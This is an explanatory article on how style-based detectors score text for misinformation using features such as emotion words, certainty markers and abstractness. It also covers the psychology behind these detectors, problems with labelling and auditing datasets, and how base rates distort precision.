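# Detecting misinformation from writing style: how it is done and where it fails

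## What a style-based detector does

A style-based detector is a program that tries to identify misinformation by its wording, without checking its claims. Misinformation, in the broad sense, is false or misleading information, whether or not its author means to deceive. The detector measures properties of the prose, such as sentence length or the share of emotional words, and turns the measurements into a score. Researchers, mostly in computational linguistics, have applied the idea to news since about 2015, and they took much of it from an older field, the psychology of lie detection.

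### From text to score

Suppose that this invented item appears on a local website:

> Terrifying truth about Eastmere's water! The council has always lied to us. Everyone knows the supply was never safe, and our families are undoubtedly suffering.

The program splits the item into 25 words and three sentences, then looks up each word in prepared lists. Three words, "terrifying", "lied" and "suffering", are on the list of emotional words, so the emotional load is 12 per cent. A second list holds certainty markers, which are words that raise or lower the writer's commitment to a claim. Three of these, "always", "never" and "undoubtedly", make up another 12 per cent of the item. The program also finds one exclamation mark.

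A simple classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Take a starting value of −3, a weight of 0.15 for each percentage point of emotional words, the same for certainty markers, and 0.5 for an exclamation mark (all made up for the example):

$$z = -3 + 0.15 \times 12 + 0.15 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.1, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.1}} \approx 0.75$$

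With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags the item. No step of the calculation involves Eastmere's water.

In practice, the program fits the weights to training data, a set of articles already labelled real or fake. In *A Survey of Fake News*, Zhou and Zafarani (2020) formally define the task as using *n* labelled articles, each represented by *k* feature values, to find a function that maps a new article's feature values to 0 (true) or 1 (fake).

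*Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, 2026) describes a detector typical of the smaller ones in use. It marks an article as "certain" if its certainty words outnumber its uncertainty words. It also uses a sentiment score between −1 and +1, a readability formula, a count of quotations, dates and phrases like "according to" per thousand words, and several features that need a language model. On one collection of 1,637 articles, the combined features reached an AUC of 0.79. AUC is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen fake article as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

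### Three families of detection

*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) sorts detection methods into three families, based on whether they rely on knowledge, context or style.

Knowledge-based detection is fact-checking, by people or by machine. The automatic version usually breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object. For example, "Donald Trump is the president of the U.S." becomes (DonaldTrump, Profession, President). The system then looks for each triple in a knowledge graph, a large network of recorded facts. If a triple is missing, the builder has to choose whether to count the claim as false (a closed-world assumption) or unknown (an open-world assumption). The choice matters a good deal for news, because the graph may not include recent events yet.

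Context-based detection studies how a story spreads. It usually represents the spread as a cascade, a tree with the first person to share the story at its root and a branch to everyone who passed it on. The detector uses the cascade's depth, breadth and speed as features, which give some information about whether the story is true. *Fake News Early Detection* (Zhou, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of about 126,000 stories on Twitter in which false stories travelled farther and faster than true ones.

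The style family uses only the text. Other classifications differ slightly. Zhou and Zafarani add source credibility as a fourth perspective, and *SARC* (2025) puts detection with large language models in a separate class, although such a model can belong to any of the families because it may judge wording, recall facts or search for evidence.

Developers use style for practical reasons. Fact-checking is slow. For the collection that Potthast and colleagues used, five journalists at BuzzFeed, an online news company, checked 2,282 posts claim by claim to cover just seven weekdays of output from nine publishers. A style-based program needs no archive of evidence and no data about users, and counting words takes very little computation. The program can also run as soon as a post is published, before it has spread. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes spread signals at that stage as often sparse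 or missing.

The head start may be short, though. *SOK* (2021), a survey of the field, reports a spread-based model that identified fake news within five minutes after it began circulating, with 92 per cent accuracy on the Chinese platform Weibo and 85 per cent on Twitter. Style loses much of this advantage where a few minutes of exposure do little harm. A platform that wants to screen a post before anyone sees it still has only the text, and perhaps the name of the source.

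### The Undeutsch hypothesis

A style-based detector can work only if wording is connected with truth. The reason to expect such a connection comes from the courtroom. In 1967 the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch proposed that accounts of events a person has lived through differ in content and quality from accounts of imagined ones. This *Undeutsch hypothesis* responded to a practical problem in trials for sexual offences, where the court often had no evidence beyond a child's word against the defendant's (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, *Verbal Lie Detection*, 2022).

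According to Iffland, Volz and Gubi-Kelm (2024), in *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods*, a statement has high "quality" if it ties actions to a time, a place and the witness's routine, fits them into a chain of events, and reports conversations that suit the situation. Admitted gaps in memory and remarks that discredit the witness also count in its favour, since a liar would tend to leave them out. The reasoning is that a truthful witness draws on a memory of one particular event, while someone inventing a story has to build it from general knowledge of how such events usually go, which tends to make it schematic and vague.

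In the late 1980s Günter Köhnken and Max Steller published a list of 19 such criteria under the name Criteria-Based Content Analysis. Vrij and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which truthful statements scored higher than fabricated ones, by 0.55 standard deviations for adults and 0.78 for children. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random truthful statement by an adult outscores a random fabricated one about 65 times in 100. Experts who use the list in court compare the statement with what they would expect from the witness, given the witness's age and ability and the complexity of the event, rather than applying a fixed cut-off.

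The hypothesis reached news through computer programs that searched for deception at scale. Zhou and colleagues cite Undeutsch when they suggest that fake news may differ from true news in writing style, and they then count words, parts of speech and grammatical rules. But a witness describes her own experience, while a reporter mostly describes other people's, using interviews and documents, so even a scrupulous article may lack the signs of first-hand memory. A program also typically applies one set of weights to everybody, whereas an expert assessing testimony adjusts her expectations to each witness.

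Single words have also done worse at detecting deception than the criteria they replace. Vrij and colleagues report that self-references, negative emotion words and variety of vocabulary showed no relation to deception, although researchers had tested each at least 22 times. They say word counting remains popular because computers can do it. Zhou and Zafarani themselves caution that the psychological theories concern deceptive statements and testimony, and leave to further research whether the same differences appear in fake news.

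Builders have two other arguments that don't depend on memory. The first is that people who write fake news want readers to click and believe, and may choose a striking style to persuade them. The second, which appears in *We Built a Fake News & Click-bait Filter* (2018), is that they are different people from mainstream journalists and write differently without meaning to. Both arguments give some reason to expect the Eastmere item to stand out, but much less reason to expect this of a falsehood that a practised writer puts into calm, edited prose. *SARC* notes that professional editing and language models increasingly blur the stylistic boundary.

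### False, deceptive, misleading

The Undeutsch hypothesis is about fabrication, but people who run a detector usually care about whether a text is false or whether it will leave readers with a false belief. These three properties are easy to confuse, but even an ordinary text can have one without the others.

Whether a statement is false and whether its writer means to deceive are separate questions. If a laboratory finds 40 micrograms of lead per litre in Eastmere's water and a clerk mistakenly types 4, the notice is false, but the clerk did not mean to deceive anyone. If a blogger who believes the water is clean makes up a story about contamination, and the story happens to be correct, the blogger has tried to deceive with a true statement. If the council takes fifteen samples and publishes only the twelve clean ones, every figure is accurate, but residents are misled into believing the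 water is fine. Zhou and Zafarani list this practice, cherry-picking, as "commonly factual" in content but misleading in intention.

Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, say that A deceives B if A tries to make B believe some proposition P that A believes to be false. P may in fact be true, and A may never state it. They call the deception *explicit* if P is part of the literal content of what A says, and *implicit* if A relies on B to infer P from A's words and what B already knows.

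In their example, Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers, "I saw him in the cafeteria." She did see him there, but she also saw him leave, and she expects Bob to conclude that Jim may still be there. Alice has deceived Bob with a true statement. Fake hotel reviews can work in the same way. "This hotel is excellent" might be accurate, but the reviewer falsely implies that they stayed there.

The cafeteria answer also shows a limit that better features cannot remove. An honest Alice, who had not seen Jim leave, would have used the same six words, so a program that receives only the sentence must give both Alices the same score. Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed the experimental evidence on deception cues and concluded that detecting an author's intention from text alone may be impossible in principle. Detecting falsity is similarly difficult. "The laboratory measured 4 micrograms" and "The laboratory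 measured 40 micrograms" have the same number of words, grammar and emotional tone, but at most one of them is true of a given sample. A style-based detector can therefore succeed only where false or deceptive texts tend to be written in a recognisable style, and it will misjudge the texts that are exceptions.

### Style and content

Style is how an author expresses a text's content, meaning its subject and claims. Punctuation, grammatical structure, and function words such as "the", "of" and "but" fit this definition best because they change little with the subject. Gröndahl and Asokan point out that function words have worked well for identifying authors, probably for this reason.

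Most other features reflect a mix of style and content. "Terrifying" is a choice of tone in an item about water tests, but "killed", which may appear on the same list of emotional words, can hardly be avoided in a sober report of a murder. "Never" may be exaggeration, or it may be part of the fact that the article reports. The click-bait filter from 2018 includes words that occur unusually often in fake articles among its features of an author's style. One of the words most strongly tied to the fake class was "chemtrails", the name of a conspiracy theory about aircraft spraying chemicals. That word identifies a topic, so a careful debunking of the theory would contain it too.

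The definition of fake news style in general use does little to keep topic words out. Zhou and Zafarani define it as any set of measurable characteristics that represents fake news content and separates it from true news. Researchers also have an incentive to include topic words, because they can raise test scores. When Cao and colleagues gave their classifier the frequencies of all the words in an article, it reached an AUC of 0.96, far above what their small set of interpretable features achieved. They explain that the full vocabulary can capture topics, names and other words specific to the collection, as well as style. A higher score on such a test may reflect more knowledge of what that particular batch of fake news was about.

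### Counting a detector's errors

Four numbers recur in nearly every evaluation. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that the program flagged rightly. *Recall* is the share of all the target texts, such as misinformation, that the program flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a program cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. The *base rate* is the share of misinformation among all the texts the detector will process.

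The base rate can vary widely between sources. Potthast and colleagues recovered 1,627 of the articles that the BuzzFeed journalists had checked. The journalists had rated 299 of them, or 18 per cent, as mostly false or as a mixture of true and false. The figure was 8 in 826 (about 1 per cent) for articles from mainstream publishers and 225 in 545 (about 41 per cent) for those from highly partisan right-wing publishers.

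The table shows the results for 1,000 texts at each of the three base rates, using a detector that catches 70 per cent of misinformation and wrongly flags 30 per cent of everything else. These rates are only illustrative, and are roughly those Iffland and colleagues cite for Criteria-Based Content Analysis of testimony.

| Base rate | Misinformation flagged | Misinformation missed | Other texts flagged | Other texts passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
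|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 297 | 693 | 2% | 70% | 0.04 |
| 18% | 126 | 54 | 246 | 574 | 34% | 70% | 0.46 |
| 41% | 287 | 123 | 177 | 413 | 62% | 70% | 0.66 |

The detector is the same in every row. At a base rate of 1 per cent, 297 of the 304 texts it flags contain no misinformation. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would hide this problem, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate at that base rate. Test collections rarely contain so little misinformation. In the three that Cao and colleagues used, fake articles make up about a fifth, a third and a half of the total.

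## Choosing what to label as misinformation

Before a program can learn what misinformation looks like, someone has to label the training texts. The builder must decide whether to label single claims, whole articles or publishers, and who will assign the labels. Training treats every label as correct, so the program learns any systematic error in the labels.

### Labelling claims

A claim here is a statement of one or two sentences. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 claims from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking website. A PolitiFact editor had rated each claim on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire" and written a report with links to the evidence. Wang read a random sample of the reports and usually agreed with the rating, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

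This labelling is careful, but it produces very little text. A journalist researched each statement and wrote a report on it, yet the statements average only 18 words, which leaves little style to measure. Wang's best text-only program chose the right rating 27 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for always guessing the most common rating.

Even a careful label can be wrong for the sentence it is attached to, because the verdict often depends on context outside that sentence. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Tian and colleagues, 2024), a large audit of misinformation datasets, gives the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. The audit also found a statement in a successor to LIAR that PolitiFact had rated false because it accompanied a fake video, although the statement doesn't mention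 the video and would be true by itself. Labels also go out of date. In September 2020, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP rated as false a claim that a Lysol disinfectant had been tested against the new coronavirus, but the manufacturer later had a product that fit that description.

Most classifiers sort texts into two classes, so the builder must also divide PolitiFact's scale in two. *TELLER* (2024), which presents a fake news detector, puts "barely true" in the false class and does not say where "half true" goes. The choice can change the data a good deal. Thibault and colleagues counted 44 per cent of LIAR's statements as false in the first version of their audit, and 28 per cent in a later version that adds a "mixed" class.

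### Labelling articles

A whole article gives a style-based program much more to measure. FakeNewsNet, one of the most cited collections, has 23,196 news articles. It has two parts, one of political news named after PolitiFact and one of entertainment stories named after GossipCop, a site that rated celebrity stories from 0 to 10. *TELLER* uses both parts, each with only two classes.

Fact-checked articles are hard to find. *Authentic Language in Fake News*, an essay from the US Social Science Research Council, describes a team that expected to find plenty of them online. Collecting them from fact-checking organisations was "painful, not entirely accurate", and produced about 3,000. The essay also shows why each label takes work. One story reports that a young activist lost an arm while trying to hug a great white shark. It reads like ordinary news, but the fact-checking site Snopes judged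 it fake from the website it came from and its photograph, which had appeared in a report about an alligator attack.

Having members of the public do the labelling instead of journalists can save money. According to Thibault and colleagues, the combined ratings of laypeople come close to those of professionals if the organisers can filter out unreliable raters and balance the political sides. Automatic labelling costs less still, but even leading methods often match human labels less than 70 per cent of the time.

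Labeling whole articles introduces errors no matter who assigns the labels. *MisSpans* (2026) criticizes existing datasets on this point, noting that often only part of a false article is false. If a reporter invents one quotation in a forty-sentence article, the program receives all forty sentences as examples of fake prose.

### Labelling publishers

The method that takes the least work is to rate each outlet and give all its articles that label. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) used it to label 713,534 articles from 194 outlets, an average of about 3,700 per outlet. Software collected the articles twice a day for ten months, and the labels came from eight existing assessments of the outlets. Source-based labels are common in collections of articles, the kind of data style-based detection needs most. At least six of the nine such collections that Thibault and colleagues examined use them.

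Even the outlet ratings can be unreliable. *Yesterday's News* (2024) found so many errors and inconsistencies in the NELA labels that it relabelled the whole collection. It also found that the collection attributed many articles to the wrong publisher. The new ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by lay volunteers whose judgements agree well with professional ones. *NELA-GT-2022* (2022) also relies on that website alone, but urges researchers to compare several sources of labels where they can.

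That advice matters because the choice of list can greatly change the results. *SOK* cites a study of news about the 2016 US election in which the measured share of misinformation ranged from 2 to 40 per cent, depending on the reference list. Thibault and colleagues, however, cite evidence that experts rate news sites similarly. Both findings could hold if the lists rank outlets in much the same order but cover different outlets or use different cutoffs for reliability.

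Even a correct rating of an outlet can be wrong about an individual article. Measuring how often this happens requires a collection in which someone has checked each article separately.

### Nine publishers, checked article by article

The BuzzFeed-Webis corpus, the source of the base rates given earlier, is such a collection. Its articles date from September 2016, shortly before the US election. Six of the nine publishers were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided): Addicting Info, Occupy Democrats and The Other 98% on the left, and Eagle Rising, Freedom Daily and Right Wing News on the right. The others were ABC News, CNN and Politico. The five BuzzFeed journalists took posts from all publishers and days in rotation, to avoid bias for or against any outlet.

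The journalists soon gave up on a plain division into real and fake. As Potthast and colleagues explain, hardly any fake item was entirely false, and hardly any real one was flawless. The journalists used four ratings instead:

- *Mostly true*: the post and anything it links to rest on facts and portray them accurately. Writers may interpret events in their own way, but may not invent or misrepresent anything, or add unsupported speculation.
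- *Mixture of true and false*: accurate and inaccurate or unfounded material are roughly equal, or the story rests on unconfirmed information. The rating also covers a false headline above a largely accurate story.
- *Mostly false*: most or all of the information is inaccurate, or the central claim is false.
- *No factual content*: opinion, comics, satire and anything else that makes no factual claim.

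A journalist who chose "mixture" or "mostly false" had to justify the rating. In doubtful cases a colleague gave a second opinion, and a third person settled any disagreement. A different journalist then rechecked every item rated mostly false.

For their experiments, Potthast and colleagues merged the "mixture" and "mostly false" articles into one class of fake news, which restored the two-way division. This is a problem for studying style because an accurate story under a false headline counts as fake, so a program given only the story is trained on accurate prose labeled as fake.

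A builder could have skipped the journalists' ratings and labelled every article from the six hyperpartisan publishers as fake. The table compares that label with the ratings, leaving out articles with no factual content.

| Publisher | Mostly true | Mixture | Mostly false | "Fake" label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addicting Info | 95 | 25 | 8 | 74% |
| Occupy Democrats | 59 | 25 | 7 | 65% |
| The Other 98% | 28 | 1 | 0 | 97% |
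| Eagle Rising | 106 | 47 | 25 | 60% |
| Freedom Daily | 49 | 24 | 22 | 52% |
| Right Wing News | 121 | 82 | 25 | 53% |
| All six | 458 | 204 | 87 | 61% |

Of the 749 articles, 458 were mostly true, so labelling them all as fake would be wrong 61 per cent of the time. The label would be wrong more often than right for each of the six publishers. If only "mostly false" articles count as fake, the error rate rises to 88 per cent. Labelling the mainstream publishers as real would cause far fewer errors. Of their 814 articles with factual claims, 8 were mixtures and none was mostly false.

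BuzzFeed chose these six publishers because they were prolific and partisan. Labeling articles by publisher would produce fewer wrong labels with a list of websites that invent all their stories. But rating lists also include outlets that mix accurate reports with false ones, and some of those outlets' articles would still be mislabeled.

### What a program learns from publisher labels

Training adjusts a program to agree with its labels, so publisher-level labels would favour a program that recognises outlets over one that detects false articles. On the same counts, a program that identified all nine outlets perfectly from their house style, without regard to truth, would score 100 per cent accuracy against the publisher-level labels. A program that flagged exactly the 299 articles that the journalists rated as mixtures or mostly false would score only 70 per cent, because its verdicts on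 458 mostly true partisan articles and 8 mixed mainstream ones would count as mistakes.

Judged by the journalists' ratings, a classifier that flagged everything the partisan publishers wrote would have a recall of 97 per cent and a precision of 39 per cent. It would catch nearly all the misinformation, but 61 per cent of what it flagged would not be misinformation.

Real programs identify outlets less perfectly, but some collections make it easy. In the ISOT collection, every real article comes from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from websites that PolitiFact considered unreliable. Thibault and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the collection's 40 most frequent words other than function words. It reached an F1 of 0.92, averaged over the two classes. The date of an article alone gave 0.88, so outlet style is only part of the explanation. In either case, the program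 has found a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label but doesn't make a text true or false. A shortcut based on outlets is of little use on articles from publishers that weren't in the program's training data.

### No class for true but misleading text

Better checking would remove many of these errors, but it would not show how to label a notice like the Eastmere council's, which reported only the clean water samples. The "mixture" label in the BuzzFeed guidance doesn't fit, because nothing in the notice is false or unfounded. The notice would probably pass as "mostly true", although a strict journalist might object that it fails to portray the facts accurately. Claim-level labels have the same problem if each sentence is labeled separately, since every sentence is true. A publisher-level label would depend on the council's reputation.

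Some fact-checkers have a category for such cases. FakeCovid, a collection of claims about Covid-19, includes the rating "misleading", and VERITE, which pairs images with captions, includes "out of context". These distinctions tend to disappear when researchers combine collections. Thibault and colleagues converted all labels to true, false, mixed or unknown, which put VERITE's out-of-context items in the false class.

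Researchers also commonly leave out texts that are hard to label. *FakeSpotter* (2026) collected 653 texts, mainly from Twitter/X and LinkedIn, and labelled 280 as false and 250 as true. It excluded the other 123, almost a fifth, as "undetermined". A detector in use would have to score texts like those too.

If the council's notice stays in the data labelled as real, a detector trained on that data learns to treat the notice's calm, exact wording as a sign of reliability. In testing, a detector that flags the notice is marked down for a false alarm. A high score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a detector can recognise misleading framing, the selection and arrangement of facts so that one reading stands out.

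### How many datasets hold up

Thibault and colleagues gathered 75 misinformation datasets and closely examined 45 of them, 36 made up of claims and 9 of articles or other longer texts. They ran up to three tests on each, depending on what information it contained.

The keyword test that revealed the problem with ISOT found suspiciously predictive words in 12 of 34 datasets, including 6 of the 8 article collections it covered. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets about US politics, the name "Harris" appears 2,584 times in false tweets and never in a true one. A program trained on those tweets could learn to treat any mention of Kamala Harris as a sign of falsehood.

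For the time test, the researchers tried to predict the label from the date alone, or from the leading digits of a tweet's identification number, which encode when it was posted. Ten of 19 datasets failed this test. On Twitter16, a collection of 818 tweets, predicting from those digits gave an F1 of 0.96. This can happen when researchers collect true and false items from different periods. The program can then learn which events were in the news instead of how false items differ from true ones.

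The feasibility test is whether anyone could check a text using only its words and a web search. A dataset failed if this was impossible for more than a quarter of its texts, and 27 of 38 failed, including LIAR. Without a search, at least half of the claims were impossible to check, and a program that only measures style does not search the web. The line between checkable and uncheckable claims is uncertain, since the eight people who judged them agreed with each other only 77 per cent of the time. For the article collections, the researchers relied on a language model, which tended to rate more texts as checkable than people did.

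*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), an audit of datasets for automatic fact-checking, found similar problems even after its researchers removed unverifiable statements. They used language models to pick out suspect labels among 1,749 examples, then inspected 344 of the examples by hand. They judged 159 ambiguous, or 9 per cent of the total. The true share is probably higher because they did not inspect the rest.

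Thibault and colleagues don't give a total for usable datasets, but in their results only 7 of the 38 that were given the feasibility test passed every test they were given. Five of the seven consist of claims, and in four of those, people or programs made the statements from Wikipedia text or from questions, such as Google searches. The false statements in those four are useful for testing fact-checkers but have little to do with how people write misinformation. The other two datasets are collections of articles. In FakeNewsAMT, which has 480 articles, crowdworkers were paid to write the fake ones, so the labels are correct but the style is that of people imitating fake news. FA-KES has 804 articles about the war in Syria and is the only dataset that was given all three tests and passed them all.

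## Measuring emotion, abstractness and certainty

A classifier works on numbers, so a program first has to turn each labelled text into measurements. Developers pay most attention to how emotional, how abstract and how certain a text is, because these qualities come up repeatedly in research on lying. Gröndahl and Asokan link emotion and certainty to the wish to persuade, and missing detail to a lack of first-hand knowledge.

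### Emotional load

Emotional load is usually the number of emotion words per 100 words, as in the first Eastmere item. Choosing the emotion words is the difficult part. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2025), in *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content*, used only eight: "urgent", "emergency", "fear", "panic", "alarming", "crisis", "warning" and "disaster". They kept the list short to avoid words with an ambiguous tone, and acknowledge that it underestimates emotional language. The much larger NRC Emotion Lexicon, from Canada's National Research Council, records which of eight emotions, such as fear and trust, people associate with each of about 14,000 English words.

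The most widely used tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a proprietary program that psychologists began developing in the 1990s. The 2022 version has a dictionary of over 12,000 words, word stems, phrases and emoticons in more than 100 categories. It checks each word of a text against the dictionary and reports the percentage that falls into each category. The categories overlap, so a word for anger also counts as negative emotion, emotion and "affect", which also includes positive and negative judgements.

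Thousands of studies use LIWC, but independent checks of its counts are rare. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective for the analysis*, ran the 2022 version on 2,771 words by eight users of a white nationalist forum, then checked 15 categories by hand. For emotion words, precision was 98 per cent but recall was only 59 per cent. For anger, recall was 42 per cent (10 of 24 expressions). Most misses came from gaps in the dictionary. Its affect category contains "regret" and "guilt", for example, but not "sorry".

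Twenty-four expressions of anger are a small sample. Extremist posts also differ from the newspaper articles, tweets and books that LIWC's developers drew on, so recall may be better on news. A classifier can still work when recall is low. If LIWC misses four in ten emotion words in both real and fake articles, the more emotional articles still tend to score higher. The comparison becomes less reliable when one class uses more of the slang or insults that the dictionary lacks.

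Sentiment tools instead score whole sentences. Collins and Boyd (2025) used two of them, VADER and CoreNLP, in *Automating the Detection of Linguistic Intergroup Bias Through Computerized Language Analysis*. VADER combines a word list with rules to produce one score, which counts as positive above 0.05 and negative below −0.05. CoreNLP, from Stanford University, uses a trained model that accounts for negation and contrast, and sorts sentences into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". Both tools measure the direction of feeling more than its amount, so a sentence full of both hope and dread can score close to neutral.

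### Abstractness

The social psychologists Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler published the *linguistic category model* in 1988 to describe how people talk about one another. "Anna hit Ben" reports an act that a camera could record. "Anna hurt Ben" interprets the act, "Anna hates Ben" describes a lasting state, and "Anna is aggressive" describes her character without mentioning any event. The model gives these four kinds of word weights from 1 to 4:

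| Kind of word | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | hit, yell, walk | 1 |
| Interpretive action verb | help, tease, avoid | 2 |
| State verb | admire, hate, appreciate | 3 |
| Adjective | honest, reliable, optimal | 4 |

A text's abstractness is the average weight of these words. If *D*, *I*, *S* and *A* are the numbers of words of each kind, in the order of the table, then

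$$\text{abstractness} = \frac{1 \times D + 2 \times I + 3 \times S + 4 \times A}{D + I + S + A}$$

Some verbs fit the scheme awkwardly. "Surprise" and "amaze" describe an action through the feeling it causes, and *A Preliminary Investigation into Effects of Linguistic Abstraction on the Perception* groups them with the interpretive verbs. Some researchers add nouns with a weight of 5, since a noun, as in "Anna is a bully", generalises about a person even more than an adjective does. Collins and Boyd know of no psychometric test of these weights, for instance of whether an adjective is four times as abstract as a descriptive verb.

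Trained people can apply the model fairly consistently, but they don't always. Two coders in Collins and Boyd's study reached a weighted kappa of 0.86. In *The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion*, two coders' scores correlated at only 0.59, just under the study's minimum of 0.60.

An automatic version looks up verbs in a dictionary of 7,489 common verbs and finds adjectives and nouns with a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word's grammatical role. Collins and Boyd tested such programs on 76 short texts in which people described a fictional foreigner. The programs estimated a bias index, the abstractness of a text's favourable sentences minus that of its unfavourable ones. The estimates had correlations of 0.35 to 0.46 with the hand-coded index.

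Collins and Boyd call these results promising, but even a correlation of 0.46 leaves 79 per cent of the variation unexplained. The results also depended heavily on the sentiment tool. With the same verb dictionary and method of splitting sentences, the average index was 1.99 with VADER, which made the writers look clearly favourable to the foreigner, and −0.54 with CoreNLP, which made them look slightly hostile. The average by hand was 0.25.

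The weight for nouns is a particular problem in news. A weight of 5 may suit nouns that pass a sweeping judgement on a person, such as "bully", but it also gives a high abstractness score to a report full of concrete nouns such as "pipe" and "valve". Strik Lievers (2021), in *The linguistic dimensions of concrete and abstract concepts*, reports that people rate English nouns as more concrete than other parts of speech.

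*Concreteness ratings* measure how abstract a text is by scoring its words individually. In the most widely used set, crowdworkers rated nearly 40,000 English words from 1 to 5. Words for things people experience through the senses or action, such as "jump", got high ratings, and words for ideas, such as "justice", got low ones. A program averages the ratings of the words it recognises in a text. Words with two meanings, such as "bank", get a single rating.

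In *A Concrete Example of Construct Construction in Natural Language*, Yeomans compared nine automatic measures of concreteness with human judgements or experimental conditions in nine collections of advice and descriptions. After allowing for text length, the crowdsourced ratings correlated with concreteness at 0.16 in advice and 0.13 in descriptions. The automatic category model did better in descriptions, at 0.26, but had no detectable relation to concreteness in advice. Some measures correlated negatively with each other. In advice, word count correlated with concreteness at 0.54, far higher than any of the automatic measures.

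None of Yeomans's collections consists of news, so someone building a detector can't assume that any of these measures works on news. Doubts about the measures also affect research on deception. Yeomans notes that two large studies found no consistent link between concreteness and lying, but that neither study checked whether its measures captured concreteness.

The most direct way to measure detail is to count specifics such as numbers, place names and times. Researchers have done this for health rumours, according to *Linguistic indicators for predicting the veracity of online health rumors* (Zhao and Fu, 2024). A named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names, dates and quantities, can do the same for articles. But an invented figure raises the count as much as a real one, and a figure can be a sign of hype as well as care. Zhao and Fu, for example, count "100%" and "99.99" as exaggerated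 language.

### Certainty

The simplest measure of certainty counts *boosters*, which strengthen a claim, and *hedges*, which weaken it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses short lists of both. The boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear". *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, combines the two counts into one score:

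$$\text{net uncertainty} = \frac{\text{hedges} - \text{boosters}}{\text{all words}} \times 1000$$

Longer lists catch more hedges, but they also include words that have other uses. The list of hedges in *Who Saw It Coming?* contains "but", "if" and "however", which often express no doubt. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier sources into a list of 536 hedging terms and had three reviewers judge the effect of each. They marked 386 as lowering certainty, 104 as neutral and 46 as raising it. A program that treated the whole list as hedges would be wrong about 28 per cent of the terms, including "definitely" and "conclusion".

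LIWC also has a certainty category, within a broader category called Cognition. Hunter and Grant measured a recall of 89 per cent for Cognition as a whole, much better than for emotion, but did not check certainty separately. They noticed that Cognition contains "true" and "false" but not "fact".

Even a perfect list of hedges would miss part of what readers perceive as certainty. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate how certain the wording sounded in about 1,500 scientific findings from news and research abstracts. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated with the ratings at 0.55, which accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation. The correlation isn't higher because a sentence can clearly express doubt without using any word on their list, as in "Further research is necessary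 to understand whether this is a causal relationship."

Pei and Jurgens also divide certainty into six aspects. A writer can be sure or unsure about a number ("approximately 250"), an extent ("mainly"), a probability ("possibly"), a condition, a suggestion for action, or the framing of the finding ("we suspect" rather than "we conclude"). Doubt about a probability or a suggestion made a sentence sound much less certain overall, but doubt about a number or an extent made little difference.

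*RIGOURATE* (2026), which studies overstated scientific claims, found that the more overstated claims used words like "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly" more often, but framing verbs like "demonstrate" slightly less often. Simple booster lists contain few words of the first kind.

Trained models have trouble with boosters as well. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested Pei and Jurgens's framing classifier on sentences rewritten to sound more certain. The classifier gave a finding worded with "suggested" a certainty score of 0.997 out of 1, and a version with "strongly support" 0.999. It could detect rewrites that made a sentence less certain, but the first score left almost no room for an increase.

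One likely reason is that strongly worded examples are scarce. In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) labelled 949 sentences from life-science papers and found 662 neutral, 237 uncertain and only 50 certain. News reports of research may not supply many more, because Pei and Jurgens compared 6,586 findings in abstracts with their descriptions in the news and found that the news versions were less certain on average.

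### General features and fine-tuned models

Most detectors also use features that are not based on a theory of deception, such as counts of function words or parts of speech. Plain word lists count these with uneven accuracy because they ignore grammar. When Hunter and Grant checked LIWC, it was almost perfect on personal pronouns, but half of the words it counted as auxiliary verbs were main verbs, such as "having" in "having a rebellious attitude". A part-of-speech tagger avoids many of these mistakes because it uses the rest of the sentence.

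Counting character sequences requires no dictionary. A program splits the text into overlapping sequences of, say, three characters, so that "leak!" becomes "lea", "eak" and "ak!", and counts how often each one occurs. The counts reflect word endings, punctuation and spelling habits, but also the topic.

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the lengths of its words and sentences. LIX, one of the simplest, adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with seven or more letters. Other features include the share of words inside quotation marks and phrases such as "according to".

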